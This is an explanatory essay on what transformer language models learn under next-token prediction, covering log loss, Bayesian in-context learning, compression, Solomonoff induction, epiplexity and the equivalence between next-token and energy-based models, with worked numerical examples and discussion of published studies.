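# What transformers learn to compute when trained to predict the next token, and why it works

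## The training objective and the question it raises

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these networks, nearly all of which are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In the first stage of training, the network learns from an enormous body of text to put high probability on the piece that actually comes next, given everything before it. Networks trained this way can translate, write software and solve mathematics problems, although nobody trained them separately for each task. Researchers have not settled what a transformer learns to compute in order to predict well, or how much of its wider usefulness that computation explains.

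### From text to probabilities

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are mostly words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The tokens received so far make up the context. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the bare model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. A surrounding program generates a reply by drawing one token from the distribution, which is called sampling, then appending it to the context and running the network again, repeating until the reply is complete.

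The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position. This vector starts off the residual stream at that position, a running record that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head compares a vector computed at the current position with vectors computed at that position and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds information from those positions to the stream in proportion to the weights. In "Anna lost her keys, so she", a head can carry information about Anna to the position of "she". The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token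 in its vocabulary.

A forward pass is one run of the network, with its weights fixed, from a context to a distribution over the next token. The number of layers is also fixed, which limits how many sequential steps a transformer can compute between one token and the next. A longer computation has to pass through the tokens the transformer writes, each of which is fed back in as input.

### The loss

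Training adjusts the weights to lower the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T the total is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 as they come up. With logarithms to base 2, the losses are 1, 2 and 0.32 bits, which add up to 3.32. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, and −log₂ 0.1 is also 3.32, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Lowering the summed loss therefore means raising the probability of the entire text. Dividing by three gives an average of 1.11 bits per token. Pretraining minimises this average over the training data, where it is called cross-entropy. Because of the logarithm,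 a confident mistake produces a large loss. A true token that the model had given a probability of 0.001 adds almost 10 bits.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, regardless of what it predicted earlier. This is called teacher forcing. In the example, a model that gave the second token a probability of only 0.25 still receives that token when it predicts the third. During generation there is no true text to supply, so the model works from its own earlier output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on distinguishing the two situations because critics of next-token prediction often confuse them. One familiar criticism is that errors accumulate during generation. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 0.87. This calculation assumes that training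 has produced a model that is right 99% of the time when given the true text. Teacher forcing may not produce such a model, and Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which it failed to.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The formula for the loss has no term for grammar, facts or reasoning, and it doesn't specify how the network should compute its probabilities. Suppose a training text contains "347 + 585 = 932". A network lowers its loss by giving high probability to "932". It could do this by memorizing the sum, by adding digit by digit and carrying, or by estimating the size of the answer and finding the last digit with a separate rule. Networks using these three methods could have the same loss on this text, but their predictions would differ on a sum that isn't in the training data.

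The training objective therefore raises three separate questions: what function the loss rewards, what algorithm the trained network uses to compute or approximate that function, and why the result is useful for tasks that nobody trained it on. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) separates function from algorithm using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the representations and procedures it uses to solve it. (Marr's remaining level is the physical parts, which in a transformer are its weights and units.) The paper compares this distinction to flight, where aerodynamics applies to every bird but species differ in how they flap and soar. Researchers can study the function with mathematics alone, since people wrote the loss down, but they have to examine trained networks to identify the algorithm.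 *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about philosophical debates over these systems, which researchers often cannot settle from the learning objective and the architecture.

Knowing that the system emits one token at a time doesn't help much either, because that output format rules out almost nothing. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even linear next-token predictors, which are far simpler than transformers, can compute any function a computer can, if they can write out intermediate tokens. But the theorem is about what a predictor can represent, and training may never find the weights needed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats three questions as separate parts of deep learning theory: what a network can express, what training reaches, and how the result behaves on new data.

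Of the three, usefulness is the most loosely tied to prediction. A base model, which has only been pretrained on text, can predict its training text well and still be a poor assistant. Kelsey Piper gives an example in a 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and it continued with invented political history. In web text, a question is often followed by something other than its answer. Whether a good predictor is also good at a task depends on the training text, on how the user phrases the request, and above all on how the learned algorithm behaves in contexts unlike those it was trained on. The algorithm therefore matters even to someone who only cares about results.

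### Four candidate algorithms

Researchers have proposed many accounts of what a transformer computes in the forward pass. Most describe it as some form of Bayesian inference, optimisation over the context, search, or retrieval and heuristics. Each of these terms is broad enough to fit almost any behaviour, so each needs a definition that evidence could count against.

A Bayesian predictor averages over the possible sources of a text, weighting each by its probability given the context:

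p(next | context) = Σₕ p(h | context) · p(next | h, context),

where h runs over the possible sources. Suppose the text records the tosses of one of two equally likely coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. After a single head, the biased coin has a probability of 0.64, and the correct prediction for another head is 0.76. If a transformer works this way, its outputs should follow the formula over many different contexts. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read a quantity from the network's activations, should also recover something equivalent to the 0.64. And when an experimenter alters that internal quantity, the prediction should move by the amount the formula gives.

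In optimisation over the context, the forward pass reduces an internal measure of error on material in the prompt. If the prompt lists inputs with their outputs, early layers might form a rough rule and later layers might reduce its error on those pairs. The weights don't change, and the fitted rule exists only in the residual stream. Some researchers call this mesa-optimisation because the optimiser is itself a product of training. If this hypothesis is right, successive layers should hold better and better fits to the examples, and changing one example should shift the fitted rule as the supposed optimisation step would.

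Search, in the strict sense, means producing several candidates, evaluating them and choosing among them, so evidence of search has to include the rejected candidates. Bachmann and Nagarajan's task shows why a correct answer is not enough evidence. The model is given a graph with several paths running outward from a central node, and it must write down the path that leads to a named goal. It could search by examining all the paths and picking the one that ends at the goal. It could also start from the goal and trace the only route back to the centre, which gives the same answer without comparing any candidates. Planning ahead also differs from search, because a network may settle on a later word and shape the preceding words to reach it while only ever representing one option.

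Retrieval and heuristics include recalling stored associations, copying from the context, and applying local rules that usually work. One well-studied example is the induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predicts whatever followed it. Another comes from the graph task. Under teacher forcing, once the first step of the true path is in the context, the model can find nearly every later node by looking up the one edge that leads outward from the current node, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A network that relies on such rules should do better on patterns that are common in its training data and fail when an experimenter removes the cue it relies on. This is the hardest of the four hypotheses to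 refute, because a big enough collection of rules can reproduce any finite set of test results.

The four can coexist in one network, and a network may use different methods on different inputs. A worse difficulty for experimenters is that Bayesian inference and optimisation over the context can give identical outputs. Suppose the prompt contains a single example, input 2 and output 5, produced by the rule y = w·x plus random noise. Suppose also that the noise and the prior belief about w both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes' rule then gives an average value for w of (2 × 5)/(2² + 1) = 2. An optimiser that minimises (5 − 2w)² + w², the squared error plus a penalty on large values, also arrives at w = 2. Given a new input of 3, both predict 6. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), a critique of how psycholinguists use language models, makes the general point in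 Marr's terms that many different algorithms can realise one function. To tell these two apart, an experimenter has to look inside the network or find inputs for which the methods give different outputs.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

Much of the public argument about language models skips over these distinctions. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that these models do not think and merely make statistical guesses about which word is likely to follow another. Piper replied in her column that this describes only an early stage of training, and that developers later train deployed models to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. A reader commented that every such model remains a next-token predictor at every stage, because later training shifts the distribution, and that almost all the information was already in the base model.

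In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a sum isn't thinking about either. On one influential theory, predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet people can still calculate a sum rather than guess it. Alexander argues that next-token prediction likewise shaped the network, and that the procedures the network learned can be of any kind. He cites a finding by Anthropic's interpretability researchers that Claude predicts line breaks by representing quantities as positions along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotating those curves to compare them.

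The argument shows that a network's algorithm can't be inferred from its training task, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the network has. Alexander adds that the inside of a model probably looks like a world-model. The analogy with brains gives that claim little support, since predictive coding is itself a theory and, as he says, not an exact match. The finding about line breaks is better evidence, though it covers one narrow skill.

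In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reach a similar conclusion by considering function. They argue that language models acquire new functions when developers optimise them for answering questions, just as Play-Doh, originally a wallpaper cleaner, became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. They also distinguish "next token predictor" from "stochastic parrot", the charge that a model strings words together without reference to meaning, because a system could predict tokens and still be sensitive to meaning. One of their targets was an earlier paper by Shanahan, who has since disowned the reductive reading and would now write that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it.

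McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue the opposing view in *Embers of Autoregression*, that a language model doing mathematics is best seen as a statistical next-word predictor that somebody is using for mathematics. If so, its accuracy should depend on how probable the right answer is as text, even where probability is irrelevant to the task. In their tests, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Ku and colleagues report a larger gap for counting, with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30, a common number in text, and 17% when it was 29.

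So the training task affects behaviour in ways that we would not expect if we knew only that the model does ordinary arithmetic. But these effects are poor evidence about which algorithm the model uses, because a Bayesian predictor that is unsure of its decoding would favour likely sentences, and so would a collection of heuristics learned from common text.

GPT-4 had also been through instruction tuning, which McCoy and colleagues set aside because they conjectured that the much longer prediction stage does more to shape a model. Piper, by contrast, believes that almost all intelligent behaviour comes from the later training. Neither side measured how much each stage contributes, and the balance has shifted since. The systems that companies deploy in 2026 have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a problem and training makes the successful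 ones more likely. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, compares a program that predicts a grandmaster's next move with an engine that picks the move most likely to win. His engine has explored every possible game, whereas a language model explores only a small sample of possible attempts, starting from what it learned in pretraining.

An early test suggests that the effects of next-token training can persist through later training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step, did much better than its predecessors on many of the same tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Later models may differ,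 and OpenAI has not published enough detail about o1's training to trace the cause. Evidence about what models learn from next-token prediction therefore applies first to base models, and it applies to a deployed system only to the extent that the system still uses the same mechanisms after later training.

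## What the prediction loss rewards in theory

Text can often continue in more than one way, and the loss rewards a model for giving each continuation an accurate probability, which is harder than guessing the most likely word. Suppose that in English "She ordered a cup of" is followed by "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives the two words exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits at that point. If it gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1, the average rises to 1.10 bits, because the loss is much higher when the next word is "coffee". A model that put all its probability on "tea" would guess correctly as often as possible, but its average loss would be infinite.

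### The best prediction is the true probability

A short piece of algebra shows why. Write q(x) for the true probability of token x in some context and p(x) for the model's probability. The expected log loss is −Σ q(x) log p(x), summed over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) log q(x) splits it in two:

−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the next token is, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, KL(q‖p), is the loss a model adds through its own errors. In the example, the entropy is 0.88 bits and the overconfident model's divergence is 0.22 bits. The divergence can't be negative, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so −KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(p/q) is at most log Σ p, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when p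 and q agree on every token, so only a predictor that reproduces the true conditional probabilities achieves the lowest expected loss.

The divergences at each position add up over a whole text, and each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A large error in a rare context therefore hardly changes the average loss, and an error in a context that never occurs doesn't change it at all. So a low average loss does not show how much probability a model gives to good answers to an unusual question. Researchers call this probability coverage.

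The result also concerns expected loss on new text, whereas training uses a finite sample. A model would get the lowest possible loss on that sample by memorizing its frequencies, so that after a context that occurred once, it would give 100% probability to whatever came next in the sample. The true probabilities of English are also unknown, so nobody can tell how much of a language model's measured loss is entropy and how much is error. This is one reason so many experiments use artificial data from a source the experimenters wrote themselves.

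### Learning within a sequence

Suppose that each training document records the tosses of a single coin, and that the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads with probability 0.9 or one that lands heads with probability 0.1. Over all the documents, half the tosses are heads, so a model that ignored the context would minimize its loss by predicting 0.5 every time. Its loss would be one bit per toss. The true conditional probabilities are different, because the earlier tosses are evidence about which coin produced the document.

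| Tosses so far | Probability that this is the 0.9 coin | Best prediction of heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| heads, heads | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| heads, tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After one head, for instance, the predicted probability of another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected loss on the second toss is 0.68 bits, and as the document goes on the loss per toss falls towards 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin whose bias is known. A network trained on such documents can lower its loss only by adapting to each one. Its weights don't change as it adapts, though from outside this looks like learning. The same fixed function maps the tosses so far to each of the four predictions in the table.

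The predictor's total loss is also at most one bit higher than that of a predictor given the right coin from the start, however long the document is. The predictor assigns each sequence the average of its probabilities under the two coins. This average is at least half the probability under the right coin, and halving a probability adds one bit to the loss.

Nothing here depends on there being two sources, or on their being coins. With many possible sources h, each new token x changes their probabilities by the rule

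p(h | context, x) ∝ p(h | context) · p(x | h, context),

and the Bayesian predictor uses the updated probabilities as its weights. In *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) the hidden source can be anything from the style of a text to the coefficients of a regression problem. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use the fact that for any family of sources, the Bayesian predictor that knows the family and how common each source is has the lowest expected loss, and that any other predictor's extra loss is the expected divergence between its predictions and the Bayesian ones. (In their own coin experiment, knowing the two possible biases was worth 2.290 bits over 256 tosses to the Bayesian predictor and 2.293 bits to a trained transformer.) *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes such training as amortised Bayesian prediction, meaning that the work of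 inference goes into the weights once, during training, and each forward pass then reuses it.

### Examples in the prompt as evidence about a concept

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, although their training text seldom looks like a list of worked examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to derive this ability from the training objective. Its example is a prompt with three lines, "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. Short biographies typically go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict biographies well, a model has to infer from the first sentences that the text is a biography. If it can detect the same pattern in the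 prompt, it will predict a nationality next.

In the formal version, each training document has a latent concept, which corresponds to the coin. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of n independent examples generated under one concept and separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Prompts therefore differ from training documents, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and standard theorems about Bayesian inference don't cover this mismatch.

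Xie and colleagues compare each wrong concept with the right one. The weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n · r), where n is the number of examples and r is the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the wrong and right concepts give the prompt, divided by n. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. For instance, if the wrong concept makes each example half as probable as the right one does, its relative weight falls by a factor of 1,024 after ten examples. The jumps between examples can counteract this, because they are improbable under every concept but may be less improbable under a wrong one. The theorem therefore requires each example to carry more information about the concept, measured as a KL divergence summed over its tokens, than the jump can remove. Under that condition,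 the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as n grows. Longer examples help because they add information without adding jumps.

The theorem needs several other assumptions:

- Training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and the network has learned their distribution exactly.
- The delimiter isn't much likelier under one concept than under another, and examples begin roughly as text after a delimiter would.
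- The concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data, and it makes no transition between states impossible.

The theorem assumes that the model fits the data exactly, so it doesn't show what a model actually learns in training. It also assumes that the prompt's concept is already in the data, so it explains how a model recognises a task it has seen before, but not how it handles a new one.

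Xie and colleagues' experiments support that last point. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (older networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary) on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but stayed flat when the training data contained only one concept. The ability also failed to appear when the transitions in the data were random or the prompts came from new concepts.

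Loss was a poor predictor of this ability. On one version of the data, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and answered 85% of prompts correctly, while an LSTM had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. The decomposition of the loss suggests that this can happen because prompts are improbable as documents, so what a network does with them has almost no effect on its average loss.

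### Prediction as compression

A model's predictions can also be used to compress text. In the earlier example, the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the actual token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. After three tokens the interval has a width of 0.1, the probability of the whole text. The encoder then writes a binary number that identifies this interval, which takes at most 5 bits here, compared with a log loss of 3.32 bits. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the text. The rounding happens once for the whole text, so each token in a long document adds almost exactly −log₂ p bits, and the length of the compressed file is almost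 exactly the total log loss.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured how well language models do this. They cut a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and compressed each piece separately with the weights fixed. Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, reduced the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its size, where the common program gzip managed 32.3%. Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data, so memory may account for some of that. It had trained almost entirely on text, though, and still reduced the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%, while the specialised formats PNG and FLAC reached 58.5% and 30.3%. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, and the ranking is the same.)

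Delétang and colleagues attribute the results on images and speech to in-context learning. No other explanation seems plausible, because each piece contained the only evidence of what kind of data it was. Next-token training doesn't guarantee that a model can compress such varied data. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

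These figures exclude the model, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so including it brings the compressed size of a one-gigabyte file to about 14,000% of the original. The omission matters for the popular argument that good compression proves understanding, because a program that stored the whole file could reproduce it from an empty message. A short total length shows that the predictor has found regularities in the data only if the total includes the predictor.

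### Averaging over all programs

The Bayesian predictor needs a list of possible sources, and real text doesn't come with one. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed using every computer program, with a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a program ℓ bits long, so that each additional bit halves the weight. The argument about the two coins then carries over. If one of the programs is a predictor q that suits the data, the mixture gives any sequence at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that q gives it, so

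loss of the mixture ≤ loss of q + ℓ bits.

If a 1,000-bit program predicts a source as well as possible, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, whether the sequence has ten thousand symbols or ten billion. Solomonoff also proved that the expected sum of squared errors in the mixture's probabilities, over an infinite sequence, is at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ. One predictor can therefore do almost as well on every computable source as a predictor built for that source. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect general abilities from prediction.

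No computer can run this predictor. Computing the mixture exactly requires knowing which of the programs still running will eventually print the observed sequence, and no general procedure can decide that (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*).

Training might still approximate Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs. A network trained this way converges to a computable version of the mixture if it has unlimited data, it can represent the ideal predictor, and the training method finds that predictor. They call these assumptions unrealistic and the implication tautological. In practice, larger networks predicted better, and the transformers gained a little accuracy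 on algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing strings. But nobody can compute the ideal predictions for comparison, and the researchers don't claim that their networks have Solomonoff's universality.

They also suggest that the in-context abilities of large language models could be a sign of approximate Solomonoff induction. This inference is weak, because a predictor that averaged over a far smaller family, such as the kinds of document people write, could have the same abilities.

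### What a bounded learner can extract

All of these results describe a predictor with unlimited computing power, but a transformer performs a fixed number of layers of arithmetic per token. The difference matters for cryptographic random number generators, which use a simple program to expand a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Solomonoff's predictor would have a total loss of at most the length of the program and seed in bits, and would then predict the rest of the string without error. If such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, any predictor that runs in a reasonable time will have a loss of almost one bit for every bit of the string.

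Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, answer this objection by writing the limit into the definition of information. Consider only programs P that can compute their probabilities within a time T, and choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the expected length of the data X when the program encodes it. The length |P*| is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, which is everything that looks random to that observer. For the output of a secure generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full length of the string and the epiplexity nearly constant. There is a great deal of information and almost nothing to learn. A string that repeats "01" has little of either.

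The change of definition also undermines the common argument that a language model trained to match a distribution can learn nothing beyond the process that produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective story that ends by naming the criminal. To predict the name, a model has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author may have chosen the criminal first and invented the clues afterwards.

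Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this. A program drew random rules for which of eight symbols tends to follow which, generated a sequence from them, and then hid the rules for some of the symbols. The program only had to look up its rules, not estimate them. A transformer trained on the visible rules and the sequence reached the loss that a predictor can reach only by using the visible rules and estimating the hidden ones from the sequence. An observer with unlimited compute could get the same predictions by running the generator on every possible set of hidden rules, but an observer with limited compute needs a different method.

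Finzi and colleagues also use epiplexity to explain why pretraining on text transfers so widely. They estimated that, at an equal computing budget, web text contained more of it than chess games, which contained more than small photographs. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail that the models could not predict. In another experiment, they wrote each chess game with the final board before the moves instead of after them. The reordered games had a higher loss and higher epiplexity. Models trained on them were later considerably better at judging the strength of positions, but no better at chess puzzles.

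Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task. Their simpler estimate, the area under the training curve above the final loss, relies on a heuristic and is usually several times larger than their more rigorous one. Ordinary pretraining also doesn't match the definition. P* is the best program within the time limit when program length is counted, but the cross-entropy that pretraining minimises has no term for length, and gradient descent may not find the best program.

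### Why the theory leaves the algorithm open

The two-coin documents can also be described exactly without referring to the coins. If d is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is (0.9 · 9^d + 0.1)/(9^d + 1). This formula gives every prediction in the table. A network that counted heads and tails and applied the formula would have the same loss as one that kept a probability for each coin, but it would not represent any hidden source.

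Limits on computation narrow the choice of method without determining it. Finzi and colleagues found that the best method for the same data depended on how much computation was available. They trained transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly changes by a simple local rule, to predict the row many steps later. With little computation, models that predicted the later row directly compressed the data best, probably by learning the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, models that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better with a much shorter program, probably the rule itself.

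Networks that predict almost perfectly at the training length can still differ on longer sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sequences from a family of random sources for which the Bayesian predictor is computable. On sequences of 256 symbols, the training length, the large transformer and the large LSTM both matched that predictor almost exactly. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTM continued to predict well and the transformer failed. The training loss covered only the first 256 positions, so it did not constrain either network's predictions at later positions.

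## Why exact next-token probabilities contain information about the future

A next-token model predicts each token without access to the text after it, but the correct prediction depends on what that text could be, because the true probability of a token is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it. Suppose a source produces only four sequences, AA, AB, BA and BB, with relative weights of 1, 1, 6 and 2. Sequences that start with B have 8 of the total weight of 10, so the correct probability of B as the first token is 0.8. If the weight of BA fell from 6 to 1, this probability would fall to 0.6, even though the change concerns only how sequences starting with B end.

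### Scoring whole sequences and scoring tokens

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give this dependence an exact form. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a score R, and the sequence's probability is e^R divided by the sum of e^R over all possible sequences. In the example, the scores are the natural logarithms of the weights, which are 0, 0, 1.79 and 0.69. A next-token model gives a score q to each possible token in a context, and turns the scores at that one position into probabilities in the same way. Any model of one kind can be converted into a model of the other kind with exactly the same distribution over sequences. The conversion is

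q(context, token) = r(context, token) + V(context plus token).

Here r is this token's contribution to the sequence's score. V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the continuations, and it is absent when the token ends the sequence.

In the example, we can assign each sequence's whole score to its last token, so r is zero for the first token. Then V is ln(1 + 1) = 0.69 after A and ln(6 + 2) = 2.08 after B. These are also the values of q for the first token. Exponentiating them gives 2 and 8, so B has a probability of 8/10 = 0.8. After B, the scores ln 6 and ln 2 give A a probability of 6/8 = 0.75. The probability of BA is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is its share of the total weight.

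Reinforcement learning researchers call this formula the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, assuming the best choices from then on. The soft version counts every continuation in proportion to its weight, which can lead to a different choice. With weights of 8, 1, 6 and 5 for AA, AB, BA and BB, the most probable sequence is AA, but the first token is B with a probability of 0.55. So always picking the most probable next token can miss the most probable sequence, even with a perfect next-token model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the most probable sequence can be hard even when each next-token probability is quick to compute.

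Converting token scores to sequence scores takes computation that grows linearly with the length of the sequence. The reverse conversion requires summing over all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens.

### Training without the sum

Training on examples avoids this sum. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model have the same minimum expected log loss on any data, and that the conversion turns the best model of one kind into a best model of the other. Ordinary teacher forcing trains the next-token model toward this minimum, so the objective already rewards predictions that take the endings into account. They infer that when such training fails to produce planning, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task, the cause is the difficulty of reaching the minimum, not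 the objective. But the proof assumes that q and r can be any functions, as if the model were a table with a separate entry for each context and token. A transformer has to produce all those entries from one limited set of weights.

Blondel and colleagues also bound the error when a next-token model only approximates the converted scores. If responses have at most T tokens, and q* is the exact conversion, then

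KL divergence ≤ 2T · max |q* − q|,

where the maximum is over all contexts and tokens. For responses of up to 100 tokens, getting every score within 0.01 guarantees a divergence of at most 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. The guarantee is weak in practice, because one badly scored context can ruin it even if the model almost never reaches that context.

This bound matters for post-training. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards complete responses and penalises the model for moving away from its starting distribution. The ideal result is an energy-based model that gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^reward. Training has to fit a next-token model to this energy-based model. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes this kind of fitting as "compiling system 2 into system 1", where system 2 is slow deliberation and system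 1 is fast intuition.

Blondel and colleagues trained pairs of tiny transformers, one to score whole sequences and the other to predict tokens. They used either 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, or 4 tokens and sequences of length 8, so there were only 4,096 or 65,536 possible sequences, few enough to compute exact sums. The two models' losses fell at almost the same rate to the same minimum. On data with many rare sequences, the next-token scores also approached the values given by the conversion formula. When almost all the probability was on one sequence, the predictions matched but the scores did not, because very different scores can all produce probabilities near zero. The training loss covered every possible sequence, so neither network had to predict in a context it had not trained on. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra but give little evidence about how a language model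 handles new text.

### Information about the future without search

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* describes a perfect next-word predictor in its lay summary as acting "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The "as if" matters because a network can produce the right probabilities without planning. In a sample of 1,000 sequences from the example, about 800 would start with B, so a network that merely counted first tokens would predict 0.8 without representing BA or BB. Writers often choose a word with a later one in mind, and the frequencies of their words reflect those choices. Counting works only for contexts that recur, and most long contexts occur once, so a language model needs some way to generalise, which the equivalence doesn't specify.

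The conversion also works for every next-token model. Even a table of how often each word follows each other word, which involves no planning, has an equivalent sequence-level model with its own values of V. A model's predictions also don't determine V, because adding the same number to all the scores in one context changes V there but not the probabilities. If the scores are log probabilities, V is zero everywhere. Finding V in a network's output scores is therefore no evidence that the network plans ahead, and researchers who want such evidence have to examine its internal activations.

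A model can compute the sum over endings without going through each one. If we place the four sequences in alphabetical order along a line of length 10, giving each a length equal to its original weight, AA runs from 0 to 1, AB from 1 to 2, BA from 2 to 8 and BB from 8 to 10. The sequences starting with B fill the stretch from 2 to 10, so its two ends are enough to calculate the probability that the first token is B, which is (10 − 2)/10 = 8/10.

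*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The method starts with a compression scheme whose codewords keep the alphabetical order of the original texts. All texts with the same opening then occupy one unbroken range of codes, and binary search finds its two ends. The number of search steps grows with the length of the codes, while the number of texts in the range may grow exponentially, so an exact prediction can summarise a vast number of possible futures after the procedure has examined only a few. The resulting next-token model has an expected loss no greater than the average length of the compressed text. Conversely, arithmetic coding turns any next-token model into an order-preserving compression scheme, adding at most 2 bits per text.

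### Predictions that no efficient model can make

Some sources have no such shortcut. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of text that states a large number and then its prime factors. A program can quickly generate sentences such as "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 and 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. But to predict the end of the sentence from its beginning, a model has to factor the number, and no one knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. If the sentence gave the factors first, the model would only have to multiply them.

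Mazor and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, they show that some sources can be sampled efficiently and compressed efficiently to exactly their entropy on average, but every efficient next-token model has an extra loss on them that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The compression scheme can reach the entropy because its codes don't preserve alphabetical order.

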